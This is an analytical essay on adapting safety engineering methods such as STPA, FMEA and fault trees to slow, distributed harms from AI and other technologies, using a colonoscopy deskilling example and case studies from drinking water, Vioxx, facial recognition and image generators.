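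Most proposals to use fault trees for AI still put an event at the top. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) suggests using them to trace societal harms, such as mass manipulation, back to their causes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a diagram with a fault tree on one side, the consequences on the other, and humans losing effective control of a powerful AI agent as the event in the middle. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues argue that classical methods fit AI poorly because analysts must specify in advance how a system can fail. Their review leaves out job losses and algorithmic bias, which are among the most likely sources of chronic and distributed loss, though they think some of the same questions may arise there.

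*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) comes closest to describing a slow loss. The gradual loss of control it describes has no single agent or defining event behind it, but small disruptions weaken society until "a critical event triggers a catastrophe". Its flowchart leads from widespread use of AI to displaced workers, and then to people who cannot afford basic needs. If an analyst made that last step the top event of a fault tree, ten years of falling income would not count as a loss for a household that could still pay for food and rent.

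## STPA for harm that arises in normal operation

Unlike a standard fault tree, STPA can represent the feedback between a doctor's declining skill and growing reliance on the tool.

### Losses as a control problem

STPA is based on a causal model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which losses come from inadequate control, whether or not a component fails. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, acts on a process to keep it within limits. It uses feedback to estimate the state of the process and bases its next action on that estimate. A loss can follow if the action is unsuitable, the feedback is missing or the estimate is wrong.

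Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals often broke, although the same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. When a real aircraft brakes to a stop, its nose dips slightly. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The university could have bought stronger pedals or retrained the pilots, but the best solution was to change the software to give pilots the missing feedback. The pedal failures resemble deskilling more than a crash does, because each heavy braking presumably added a little damage.

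The operators at Moerdijk also lacked feedback. According to Leveson, they thought the reactor was starting up too slowly and had no information about how fast the temperature was rising, so they added heat.

An STPA has four steps:

1. Define the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning those that would lead to a hazard in some context.
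4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might occur, or why a safe one might not take effect.

Steps 2 and 3 are the same whether the analyst is studying safety, privacy or another property, so a slow loss does not need a special version of the method.

### The colonoscopy example

For **Step 1**, the analyst already has two losses, L-1 (the fall in the unassisted detection rate) and L-2 (adenomas missed because the tool was off), and one hazard, H-1 (a loss of unassisted skill above 10%). For now, the system boundary contains one hospital, its doctors, the tool, the vendor and a regulator.

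**Step 2.** The table gives a simplified, assumed control structure, with the highest authority at the top.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The vendor and the hospital | Approves the tool; decides what records hospitals must keep | Trial results, incident reports |
| Vendor | The AI tool | Updates the software; sets how readily it marks a polyp | Error logs, complaints |
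| Hospital | The doctors' work and, through it, their unassisted skill | Switches the tool on or off for each session; schedules unassisted practice | Overall detection rate, number of examinations |
| Doctor | The examination | Moves the camera; removes polyps | Camera image, the tool's marks, laboratory results |

The AI tool controls the marks on the screen but not the doctor, who can ignore them. Its effect on the doctor's skill is neither a control action nor feedback, so a diagram of only the intended relationships would have no arrow for it. The analyst can solve this by treating unassisted skill as a process that the hospital controls through the mix of assisted and unassisted work. It is then easy to see that none of the hospital's feedback measures that skill.

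STPA gives an analyst more help in identifying deskilling than FMEA, where the analyst must already suspect it to include it. Leveson and Thomas's list of reasons why a controller might act unsafely includes a decision procedure that "becomes inadequate over time due to changes or degradation". They add that training and past experience may shape a human controller's decisions. Suppose an analyst started with only "missed adenomas" as a loss and asked why a doctor might leave a visible adenoma in place. The list would prompt the analyst to consider declining skill, and the method allows the analyst to return to step 1 and add H-1. The analyst would still need to know, or guess, that using the tool reduces practice.

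**Step 3.** Leveson and Thomas hold that a control action can be unsafe in only four ways. The table shows one example of each, with the constraint the analyst gets by inverting it.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: The hospital does not schedule unassisted practice for a doctor who uses the tool in every session [H-1] | Schedule unassisted practice for every doctor who uses the tool |
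| Provided | UCA-2: The hospital switches the tool on for a doctor whose loss of skill has already reached 10% [H-1] | Keep the tool off for that doctor until the skill recovers |
| Wrong time | UCA-3: The hospital switches the tool on too early, before a trainee has learned to find adenomas unaided [H-1] | Wait until the trainee passes a test of unaided detection |
| Too long or too short | UCA-4: The hospital keeps the tool on in all of a doctor's examinations for more than five weeks [H-1] | Interrupt assisted work with practice within five weeks |

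The five weeks come from the forgetting rate assumed earlier. At 2% a week, a doctor with no practice loses 10% of skill in just over five weeks. UCA-3 leads to H-1 only if the hospital compares trainees with the skill they would have reached without the tool.

Under the constraint from UCA-2, the doctors who are worst at finding adenomas without help would have to examine patients without it. Those patients would suffer the loss that the constraint is meant to prevent. The hospital could have these doctors practise on recorded examinations, or with a colleague watching, but someone would have to check that this restores the skill.

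UCA-4 is the natural way to describe deskilling in STPA, but it misses an important case. If the tool is on every second day, no period of assistance lasts longer than a day, so none of them is "too long". Under the rates assumed earlier, the doctor's loss of skill would still pass 10% after about 13 weeks. The harm comes from the total amount of assistance and not from the length of any one period. Leveson and Thomas allow the context of an unsafe control action to include previous actions, which makes a repair possible:

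> UCA-5: The hospital switches the tool on for a doctor who has already used it in more than a quarter of recent examinations [H-1].

An analyst can therefore include a dose in STPA by putting it in the context. The hospital then has to keep a running total for each doctor, and the limit of a quarter depends on the same assumed rates.

**Step 4.** The analyst now asks why the hospital might do what UCA-5 describes. Most of the answers involve feedback.

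- **The feedback does not exist.** The tool is on in every session, so there is no unassisted detection rate to measure.
- **The feedback is correct but misleading.** Suppose the tool is on for half of all examinations. Doctors find adenomas in 36% of patients with it, while their unassisted rate has fallen from 28% to 21%. The overall rate is 28.5%. A manager who compared this with the 28% from before the purchase would see a slight improvement.
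- **The feedback is incomplete.** A doctor also uses the tool at a second hospital, and neither hospital sees the other's records.
- **The hospital ignores the feedback.** An audit shows the decline, but managers are short of staff and think the tool will make up for it.

In some scenarios, a safe action has no effect. For example, the hospital might schedule unassisted sessions, but doctors who are afraid of missing something might switch the tool back on. Leveson and Thomas stress that an arrow in a control structure does not mean that anyone obeys the command.

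These scenarios lead to further constraints. The hospital must record assisted and unassisted detection rates separately for each doctor. The vendor must make the tool log when it is on, and the regulator must require hospitals to share those logs when a doctor works at more than one. The hospital can impose only the first constraint by itself.

An analyst can reach these results despite the weak evidence for deskilling, because STPA is a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas say it is not meant to establish what is average or most likely. However, the same reasoning would support constraints against every other plausible side effect of the tool, and the analysis does not estimate which ones matter most. Analysts usually set priorities by ranking the losses behind the constraints. That does not help the clinic choose between L-1 and L-2, since both consist of missed adenomas.

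### Where to draw the boundary

The doctor who works at two hospitals is partly outside a system boundary drawn around one of them. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction that the analyst conceives, and they advise including the parts that the designers have some control over.

The choice of system boundary affects which hazards and controls an analysis can include. If the boundary surrounds only a chemical plant, the hazard is a release of toxic gas. Whether the gas kills anyone depends on the wind and on how close people live, which the plant's engineers cannot control. If the boundary also includes the local government, the controls include zoning rules and evacuation plans, and the analyst can count "people live within reach of a release" as a hazard too. The wider boundary matters more over long periods, because people may move closer to the plant for jobs or cheap land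 years after its engineers finished their analysis.

For the doctor who works at two hospitals, the analyst can fix the analysis by widening the system boundary to include a regional health service, which could add up the assisted examinations at both. The shopping assistant that costs 200 million users 50 cents each a year doesn't need a wider boundary, because one company controls the product and could change it. STPA can therefore handle a loss spread across many people, as long as it has few causes.

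A loss with many independent causes is harder to analyze. Suppose office workers across a country use AI systems from 12 companies, and over ten years they stop checking what the systems write. A boundary around one company contains a capable controller but only a small part of the cause. Widening the boundary to the whole country takes in all of the cause but may include nobody who controls it. The advice to include what the designers can control then conflicts with the need to include what produces the loss.

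Some practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed about STPA found it hard to set meaningful boundaries and questioned how anyone could draw a control structure for ecological harm. One participant liked the control structure because it limited where problems could come from, instead of "constantly overextending". That limit is useful to a product team, but it may exclude most of the causes of a societal loss.

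### Four conditions for control

Thomas gives four conditions that a controller must meet, which he takes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. The controller needs a goal, the power to affect the system, the ability to observe its state, and a model of the system. Thomas argues that accidents occur because one or more of these conditions was not met. The conditions are also a good test of whether anyone could control a slow loss spread over society, such as the decline in checking.

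**Goal.** A hospital can aim to keep its loss of skill below 10%. None of the 12 AI companies aims to preserve a country's habit of checking, and some may profit from its decline if people who check less use the product more. Stakeholders may not agree that the decline is a loss. Few people now regret that calculators reduced practice at long division, and a company could say the same about checking.

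Even a controller whose goal is to prevent the loss may need more than a single target. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who examine how safety management borrows from control theory, list four similar conditions but replace the goal with a "preference function", which in control theory is a rule for ranking outcomes. The hospital needs one to decide how many extra misses under L-1 it would accept to prevent one miss under L-2. A government that wanted to preserve checking would have to weigh it against the time people save by not checking.

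**Power to act.** The hospital can switch the tool off, but each of the 12 AI companies can change only its own product. If the companies had equal market shares and one completely stopped the decline among its users, eleven-twelfths of the loss would remain. Users who disliked the change could move to a competitor. A regulator could set rules for all 12 companies, but new rules can take years, and the products may change several times before the rules take effect.

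**Ability to observe.** Slow losses are hard to observe even in a hospital. The 19 Polish doctors averaged 34 unassisted examinations each in the three months after the tool arrived. With so few, chance would typically move a doctor's detection rate by about eight points in either direction, which would hide the 2.8-point drop that corresponds to H-1. A national survey of how often people check AI claims would have enough people to avoid this problem, but might have no baseline, because nearly everyone would already be using AI. The companies' logs would not show whether a user had checked a claim elsewhere.

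**Model.** The hospital has an equation for skill, although its rates are guesses, and plausible changes to them move the permitted share of assisted examinations from 10% to 50%. No comparable equation exists for a country's habit of checking. People would also change their behavior in response to attempts at control. If a regulator required companies to put a warning on unverified text, readers might assume that text without a warning had been checked.

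A model can also go out of date. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, criticises STPA for assuming that analysts can find most hazardous scenarios during design, although AI components and working conditions keep changing afterwards. He adds that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so twenty yes-or-no variables allow more than a million combinations. He proposes that designers define a limited set of operating scenarios, and that the system check during use whether its parts still agree on which one applies and move to a safe mode if they do not.

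A clinic could use this idea by checking a doctor's recent practice before each unassisted session. Harel's proposal is less suited to the national decline, because it relies on a controller that can recognise normal operation and suspend it. If all offices gradually check less, their behaviour may remain consistent throughout. Harel acknowledges that his framework still needs formal definition and empirical testing.

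Slow, widely spread losses can still be controlled. Hearing loss from workplace noise builds up over decades and affects workers in many thousands of companies, yet the American noise rule meets all four conditions reasonably well. The regulator has a goal, employers have the power to act, yearly tests show the state of each worker's hearing, and researchers have estimated how exposure leads to harm. But the decline in checking has no equivalent of each exposed worker's identifiable employer, or of the decades of data available to the noise researchers.

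### Whether influence counts as control

Leveson and Thomas say STPA works for any emergent property, meaning one that arises from how a system's parts interact, and for any loss that stakeholders find unacceptable. They also count regulation, insurance, the courts, culture and individual self-interest as forms of control. Leveson wrote in 2026 that analysts can use the approach for "most any type of loss".

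But markets, habits and culture often influence people without anyone controlling them. If clients stop paying extra for reports that a human has checked, firms may stop checking, although nobody decided that they should. In explaining how to draw a control structure, Leveson and Thomas write that the ability to influence something "does not automatically imply control", because control involves purposeful decisions to achieve a goal. They add that control typically involves supervision and is closely related to authority. A market has no goal and doesn't supervise anyone, so it doesn't control firms in this sense.

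The two positions are compatible if culture and self-interest count as control only when someone uses them for a purpose. Leveson and Thomas say that the design of incentives can partially control human behaviour, which implies a designer. A hospital that pays doctors to keep up their unaided skill uses self-interest as a control. A habit that spreads without anyone intending it is better treated as a disturbance that a controller should counteract. This reading preserves most of their claim, but it means STPA applies fully only where somebody could be that controller.

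They also reply that, in practice, mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference. An analyst who labels a control action as feedback will miss it in step 3, but will examine the same arrow in step 4 and find the same scenario. This does not help if the analyst left out a market's influence altogether because it was neither control nor feedback.

In a footnote in the handbook, Leveson and Thomas separate the system theory behind STPA from complexity theory, which they say explains the adaptive behaviour common in nature and social organisations. They argue that system theory is enough for engineering, including the design of organisations. Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) also has an appendix on the two theories. The footnote supports using STPA on a hospital, which has managers who can redesign it, much more than on a whole society, which nobody designs.

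The handbook's chapter on organisational and social analysis has the same limit. Its worked example is a company that wants to deliver products on time, within budget and to its customers' satisfaction. Some of the company's problems build up slowly, such as poor skill development. In the control structure, four managers at the same level are supposed to coordinate their projects, but nobody is responsible for making sure they do. The 12 AI companies are in a similar position, except that the four managers have a boss who can assign that responsibility.

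Researchers also disagree about how well STPA suits AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports that an adapted version could trace algorithmic harms to possible controls, and its case studies support using that version for AI governance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats the question as open, partly because developers often specify AI systems through examples instead of step-by-step procedures.

Evidence from other industries does not settle whether STPA works for slow losses. Leveson relies mainly on a comparison at a fertiliser plant between STPA and HAZOP, a method that looks for deviations from intended operation. The HAZOP team missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team found it, though it was less than half the size and did not know about the fire. This is good evidence that STPA can reveal flaws in a design whose parts all work, but a fire is a discrete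 event rather than a slow loss. Leveson also says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

The objection is strongest when no controller exists. Leveson and Thomas say an analyst needs at least one controller, one control action and one controlled process to continue past modelling the control structure. They allow diagrams in which nothing controls a process, but advise reviewers to check for this because it often indicates a mistake. For the decline in checking, a diagram with no controller might be accurate.

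The analyst can then add a controller that does not yet exist, such as a public body that measures how often people check AI output and can require changes to products. Engineers routinely do this early in a design, and it works because they can build what they have drawn, but an analyst at an AI company cannot create a public body. Finding that a controller is missing is still useful, particularly if the analyst describes what the controller would have to observe and what powers it would need. The finding is not a safeguard, though, so the analysis should list the loss as uncontrolled until somebody takes on the role.

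Such a finding also gives little indication of how serious the loss is. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, not by the probability and severity of failures. If nobody controls either the decline in checking or the decline in long division, the two are equally risky by this definition. An analyst deciding which one deserves a new public body would have to estimate the size of each loss, and none of STPA's four steps does that.

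## What happened when analysts applied the methods to such harms

Analysts have applied these methods to contaminated drinking water, to a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks, and to AI systems that score patients, recognise faces or generate images. Most used STPA or the STAMP model behind it, and one team also used FMEA. How useful each study is depends on whether the analysts recorded a chronic or distributed loss, whether the method led them to it or they already knew about it, and what safeguard they proposed.

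### Drinking water and a painkiller

Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, applied an early form of STPA to the public water system of Ontario, Canada. The hazard was public exposure to harmful contaminants, such as E. coli, through drinking water. She started with the wells and worked upwards through the local utility to three provincial ministries, deciding what each should control and what feedback it would need. Her hazard would cover a contaminant that slowly harmed people over decades as well as one that made them ill overnight, because it doesn't require an event.

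Her main example, however, is an outbreak in Walkerton, a town of 4,600 people. In May 2000, heavy rain carried manure from a farm into a shallow well there, and about 2,300 people fell ill and seven died. As with the corroded tank, the loss was sudden but the cause developed slowly, in this case through years of weakening controls. Regulators knew the well was vulnerable when it was new, but set no special conditions for operating it. The utility's staff had added too little chlorine and falsified records, and some of their bad practices went back 20 years. In the 1990s the provincial government cut the environment ministry's budget by 42%, closed the public testing laboratories and stopped monitoring drinking water.

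Leveson added a system dynamics model to represent the slow part. Such a model describes how quantities raise or lower one another over time. In this one, budget cuts reduce oversight, and the risk of infection grows. Accidents eventually become more frequent, the public stops pressing for less regulation, and oversight recovers. Because the accidents come long after the cuts, the recovery may come too late. A chronic loss would make the problem worse, since it produces no accidents to change anyone's mind. Leveson considers the simulation tools' most serious limitation to be that they treat every variable as continuous. This is an advantage for a slow loss, because the analyst doesn't have to decide when the loss begins.

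Ontario also had evidence of a chronic loss. A Health Canada study had linked cattle density to E. coli infections and found faecal contamination in 32% of rural wells. Leveson treats the study as one of many warnings that the government ignored. An analyst could instead have counted the infections already happening as a loss, without waiting for an outbreak.

The safeguards in her analysis include automatic chlorine monitors and limits on farming near wells. Laboratories would also send their results straight to the ministry, so the utility could not hide them. These safeguards would also help against slow contamination. She argues that such a system would probably have prevented the outbreak, but she wrote after a public inquiry had explained what went wrong. Her analysis is therefore weak evidence that STPA would have found the weaknesses beforehand.

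The painkiller Vioxx is a closer match for the missed adenomas. Its manufacturer, MSD, withdrew it after a trial in which 46 patients on the drug had a serious event caused by a blood clot, such as a heart attack, compared with 26 on a placebo. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*, the difference became apparent only after 18 months. If the two groups were about the same size, the drug caused roughly 20 of the 46 events, but nobody could identify which ones.

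In *Applying System Engineering to Pharmaceutical Safety*, Leveson, Couturier and colleagues used STAMP to investigate why the drug had stayed on sale for so long and whether the 2007 American reforms would prevent a repeat. They listed two losses: patients get a treatment that harms their health, or they do not get the treatment they need. They call these "loss events", but the first, as worded, also covers a raised rate of heart attacks. The second stops the analyst from recommending that the regulator withdraw every doubtful drug, much as L-2 does for the detection tool.

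Their model of prescribing has two main loops. In one, sales pay for marketing, which leads to more prescriptions. In the other, doctors prescribe less as they learn of side effects. The second loop depends partly on a variable for how clearly people can link a side effect to the drug. Heart attacks are hard to link to Vioxx because many people have them without taking it. Doctors had written millions of prescriptions before anyone acknowledged the first severe side effects.

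Leveson and colleagues also checked whether someone was responsible for each safety goal. They found no obvious gaps, but the regulator, the drug companies and the doctors were all responsible for watching for side effects, so each could rely on the others to do it. The companies' legal duty to report side effects also gave them a reason to avoid studies that might find some.

The most useful safeguard that Leveson and colleagues support is linked health records, which would let researchers detect effects like the heart risk sooner. The reports that doctors and companies sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were not reliable enough to establish that risk, so FDA scientists had to use a database from Kaiser Permanente, a health care company. Leveson and colleagues also want Congress to pay for safety monitoring out of general funds, because fees from drug companies could discourage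 the FDA from recalling drugs.

The researchers began their STAMP analysis after the drug was withdrawn, so it did not reveal the heart risk. Much of the data they needed was proprietary or did not exist, so they used their models only qualitatively and could not estimate how many heart attacks each reform would prevent. Experts from drug companies, health care, universities and the FDA reviewed the models, which is a reasonable check on whether the pressures in them are real, but not on how strong those pressures are.

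A later master's thesis by Braden Brower, listed by MIT, may come closer to analysing a chronic loss. It uses STAMP and system dynamics to study destructive behaviour in naval shipyards, where long overhauls expose sailors to harsh conditions and a degraded quality of life. The poor quality of life is a chronic loss even for sailors who never behave destructively.

### Losses in the AI studies

In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to two American uses of machine learning. One is a score that estimates a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs, and the other is facial recognition for police investigations. They found the score in use in 27 of 51 states (counting Washington, DC). They had no direct access to the systems or their data, and worked mainly from manuals, patents, official testimony and earlier research.

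For facial recognition, the team listed losses to individuals separately from losses that exist only at the level of society. The societal losses were losses of justice, public resources, opportunities for a demographic group, and privacy. Under justice they included a population's loss of confidence in the system, which could easily be both chronic and distributed. Separate lists are a practical way to keep analysts from overlooking slower harms because wrongful arrests are vivid and easy to describe.

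The team paid less attention to slow harm in the later steps. They identified 21 hazards, and the one that most obviously builds up over time is "reinforcing classification feedback loops", in which a system's past results distort its future ones. They linked it to only one of their nine losses, but linked operator error to all nine. They also changed STPA's list of unsafe control actions to ask whether an action is excessive or insufficient, rather than whether it lasts too long or too short a time. The new wording could describe an accumulated dose better, but they applied it to the drug score only to mean a score that was too high. A correct score that did little harm at first, but made it harder each year for a patient to get treatment, would have no obvious place in the table.

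Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image tools. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such tools. They used what these people valued to define six losses for the STPA: loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. A loss of creativity or diversity would probably be slow and widely spread. But the researchers did not specify whose creativity they meant, how to measure it, or what baseline to use, so nobody could check later whether that loss had occurred.

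The list also leaves out artists' income, although the paper mentions worries about livelihoods. In one part of the study, a filmmaker uses the tool to draft a storyboard for a client. The control structure includes the filmmaker, the client and the viewer, but not the illustrator the filmmaker might otherwise have hired. If thousands of illustrators each lost a few commissions a year, the loss would be chronic and distributed, and would fall entirely on people outside the analysis.

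*From Silos to Systems* presents PHASE, a version of STPA adapted for AI, and applies it to three systems: a Dutch alarm that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian algorithm that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that help artists make storyboards. Of the 14 losses the study lists, two concern death or injury, seven concern performance (such as lost time or money), and five are "sociotechnical" (such as privacy and quality of life). The six storyboard losses and the numbers of interviews and workshop participants match those in the earlier image study, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

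The sepsis alarm resembles the colonoscopy tool because it helps clinicians notice something they might miss. The four losses in its analysis are harm to the babies, wasted time, damage to the physician's reputation, and loss of privacy. The list doesn't include loss of the clinicians' ability to recognise sepsis without the alarm. An analyst could still identify deskilling as a cause of harm to the babies by asking why a clinician might miss a case. But the study's scenarios involve clinicians who misread the alarm or trust it too much. None describes clinicians who have become worse at working without it.

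### What the methods revealed

The clearest slow harm in any of these analyses came from the image study, where Rismani and colleagues found it with both FMEA and STPA. Developers often filter non-English text out of the data they use to train an image generator. The researchers noticed that such a filter could also remove new English words and words that only some social groups use. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the tool might be unable to draw what artists from these groups asked for. The harm would grow as the language changed, without any event to mark it. The researchers had not seen this problem widely discussed.

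Analysts could find this harm with FMEA because removing English words is a failure of a filter meant to remove other languages. Deskilling is harder to find with FMEA because the colonoscopy tool works as intended. Across the three stages of the image study (preparing the data, building the product, and using it), the FMEA produced 47 failure modes and the STPA 47 unsafe control actions. The STPA also revealed problems between teams, such as the responsible AI team sending its filtering requirements too late. However, the same researcher led both analyses, which each took 10 to 12 hours per stage, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other.

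In the drug score study, STPA helped explain how a slow harm could arise. States adopted the scores to prevent addiction and overdose deaths, but the scores aim to reduce diversion (the illegal supply or abuse of prescription drugs). Doctors and pharmacists also face pressure from the combined scores of all their patients, so they may refuse a patient with a high score to protect their own ratings. That patient may then look for more dangerous drugs elsewhere. Each refusal can look like reasonable caution, but together the refusals make it harder and harder for high-scoring patients to get care.

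Jatho and colleagues report that they found the mismatch between the goal and the score in the first steps of STPA, whereas earlier researchers had needed substantial effort to find it. But Jatho and colleagues knew of the earlier research, so it is impossible to tell how much the method contributed. They also cite a California review that had already described doctors abandoning patients under the threat of prosecution. As further evidence, they note that overdose deaths rose while diversion fell, but these trends could have many other causes.

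*From Silos to Systems* makes the most direct claim about slow harm. Its abstract states that PHASE can detect hazards "from accumulation of disparate issues", which in the main text means that separate problems can combine. For example, a gap in the sepsis alarm's training data and a clinician's misunderstanding of its warnings could together lead to a misdiagnosis and a baby's death. In this example, accumulated causes lead to a sudden loss rather than a gradual one.

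The insulin example has a similar limit. One of its unsafe control actions is the pump failing to release the required amount of insulin "at a given time". A pump that released slightly too little every day could damage a patient's eyes and kidneys over many years, even if no single dose was dangerous. An analyst using PHASE could describe this by including previous doses in the action's context, as UCA-5 does for assisted colonoscopies, but the guideline does not include a specific prompt to look for accumulated exposure.

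PHASE does add one type of scenario that would help with slow losses. It has analysts consider how retraining, updates or wider use could change a system faster than its safeguards change.

The PHASE researchers recommend drawing up the list of losses from published taxonomies of harm, industry regulations and consultation with affected communities. This is sensible advice, but it means that whether an analyst includes a chronic loss depends mainly on those outside sources.

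Practitioners have a similar problem without either method. In their earlier study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Some said their quantitative tests could not capture diffuse, long-term effects. After launch, they had no rigorous way to find such effects unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them. The interviewees liked the structure of both FMEA and STPA, but many already knew something like FMEA, and they expected STPA to need more training and more coordination between teams. They had heard only a five-minute introduction to each method, with a car tyre and a surgical technique as examples, so the interviews are better evidence of how hard the methods would be to adopt than of how well they work.

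According to the interview study, an analyst could use either FMEA or STPA to make software that classifies people by gender slightly safer, but not to decide whether anyone should automate that task. The same limit would apply to an image generator if illustrators lost work whenever it performed well.

### Safeguards that depend on complaints

The proposed safeguards differ more between the health studies and the AI studies than between FMEA and STPA. Leveson's laboratories and the linked health records would both measure something across a whole population, whereas the FMEA controls in the image study often rely on user feedback. For example, the product team would watch for complaints about outdated filters and would learn from user reports that artists could not find a suitable image.

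Complaints are a poor safeguard against a distributed loss. An artist who gets a bad picture may try another word, and has no way of knowing that the developers' filter removed the first word from the training data. A better control would be to compare how well the tool handles words from different groups and years, and to repeat the test after each change to the data. The analyst could add that control to the same FMEA row without changing the method.

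Jatho and colleagues come closer to this kind of measurement. One of their unsafe control actions is that developers do not define social or ethical measures of success. They also recommend checking how often a system enters each hazardous state. A facial recognition system that was 99.9% accurate would misidentify about 5,400 people if police used it on all of New York City's 5.4 million adults. But such a measure needs data from outside the STPA. For the drug score, they had to take the error rates from a researcher who had built similar models. Only 11% of the patients in the top 1% of risk scores were true positives.

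None of the AI studies reports that anyone put its safeguards into practice and reduced a slow loss. Jatho and colleagues worked on notional versions of their two systems, and the image study describes its analyses as proofs of concept. PHASE's case studies involved more contact with developers, but its main results are the guideline and the benefits its creators observed while using it.

### Comparing the results

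The table separates what each analysis recorded from what the method contributed.

| Application | Chronic or distributed loss | Did the method reveal it? | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario drinking water (STPA and system dynamics) | The hazard allows for one, but the main example is an outbreak | No, the inquiry had already reported | Laboratories send results directly to the ministry |
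| Vioxx (STAMP and system dynamics) | Yes, a raised rate of heart attacks fits the first loss | No, the drug was already off the market | Linked health records and independent funding for monitoring |
| Drug misuse score (STPA) | Yes, including untreated pain and reduced access to care | Partly, but earlier research had described much of it | Check that the score matches the programme's goal |
| Police facial recognition (STPA) | Yes, four losses at the level of society | No, the team chose them at the start | Measures of success that include social effects |
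| Image generation (FMEA) | New and minority words missing from the training data | Apparently yes | Largely checks by developers and user feedback |
| Image generation (STPA) | The same missing words, plus broad losses such as creativity | Yes for the words, but the broad losses came from interviews and workshops | Requirements for filters and for communication between teams |
| PHASE's three cases (adapted STPA) | Possibly, in losses such as creativity and quality of life | No, the worked example of accumulation ends in a sudden death | Better feedback between teams and clearer responsibility |

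These results make FMEA look more useful than its dependence on failure would suggest. It is a reasonable choice when a slow harm comes from a step that does too much or too little of its stated job, as the word filter did. The evidence for STPA is somewhat better when people gradually change their behaviour in response to a system, as doctors may do to protect their ratings. System dynamics can model change over time, but the Vioxx researchers could not get enough data to run their full models. Whichever method they use, analysts should write down the chronic loss at the start, because the methods rarely identified it.

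The table includes no fault trees, but Leveson compared one with STPA in the same report as her work on water. The research organisation MITRE had built a detailed fault tree for a system that prevents aircraft from colliding. Her STPA analysis found everything in the tree and more. This result supports STPA for that system, though she had developed the method herself. A collision is a sudden loss, so the comparison does not show which method would do better on a slow harm, and neither does the fertiliser plant comparison. The image study comes closest to such a comparison, but it did not use separate teams.

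None of these studies checked whether a predicted chronic loss later occurred. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to validate an analysis when it predicts things that have not happened, and they ask other researchers to test the methods. The work on PHASE that followed included a pilot with graduate students, which helped improve the guideline but did not test whether its predictions came true.

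Researchers could run a fairer test without waiting years for results. They could take products whose slow effects are now well established, some harmful and some harmless, and collect documents from before each launch. They would remove the names and give the same documents to separate teams using FMEA, STPA or no formal method, with equal time and similar expertise. They would then count both the real harms each team found and the predicted harms that never appeared. Without the second count, a team that listed every conceivable side effect would get a perfect score.

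## Measuring a slow loss

A clinic that adopts H-1 promises to keep its doctors' loss of skill at or below 10%. To tell whether it has succeeded, it must decide how many examinations to count and what to compare them with. Testing whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier or shifts their political views requires the same two decisions.

### How many cases it takes

Two groups of patients will rarely have exactly the same detection rate, even if the doctors' skill is the same. Researchers usually want a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference (5% significance) and detects a real difference of a chosen size 80% of the time (80% power). To compare two proportions, p₁ and p₂, they need roughly this many cases in each group:

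n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For the Polish fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the term in square brackets is 0.377 and the squared difference is 0.0036, so each group needs about 820 patients. The two groups in the Polish study had 795 and 648.

| Change | Cases needed in each group | People affected, if 100 million are exposed |
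|---|---|---|
| 28.4% to 22.4% (the Polish clinics) | 820 | 6 million |
| 28% to 25% (the limit in L-1) | 3,400 | 3 million |
| 50% to 49% | 39,000 | 1 million |
| 50% to 49.9% | 3.9 million | 100,000 |

The second row shows a problem with L-1. At the Polish clinics' rate, doctors perform about 2,600 unassisted examinations a year. If the clinics compared one year's results with an equally large baseline group, they would miss a real three-point fall about three times in ten.

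The last two rows show why small effects on large populations are the hardest to detect. If the effect is ten times smaller, so is the total loss, but the number of cases needed to detect it is a hundred times larger. A harm to 100,000 people can therefore be too small for any affordable trial to detect, even though an accident that harmed 1,000 people would make the news.

A company with 200 million users could still find 3.9 million people for each group. Its main problem would be bias, which doesn't shrink as the groups grow, so a larger sample would only make the company more confident in a wrong result. Suppose 86% of people in one group and 74% in the other complete the final survey, and half of the first group's respondents say they are lonely. If the groups were otherwise identical, and 60% of the extra 12% who left the second group were lonely, only 48.4% of the second group's respondents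 would be lonely. The company would see a difference of 1.6 points that the product had not caused.

### What each design can attribute

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the system, so they can attribute a difference between the groups to it if similar people stay in each group. But most trials are short. The extra heart attacks among people who took Vioxx became apparent only after 18 months, so a four-week trial would probably have missed them. A trial that assigns individuals also misses changes that reach both groups. If clients stop paying for reports that a human has checked, this affects people with and without AI because they work in the same market, and the trial may find no difference between them.

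In a staggered release, some places get the system earlier than others. Suppose two of the four Polish clinics had installed the tool in January and the other two in July, and that by June the unassisted detection rate had fallen from 28% to 23% in the first pair and from 28% to 26% in the second. The second pair's two-point fall happened without the tool and might come from extra workload. If the first pair would also have fallen two points without the tool, the tool's estimated effect is the remaining three points.

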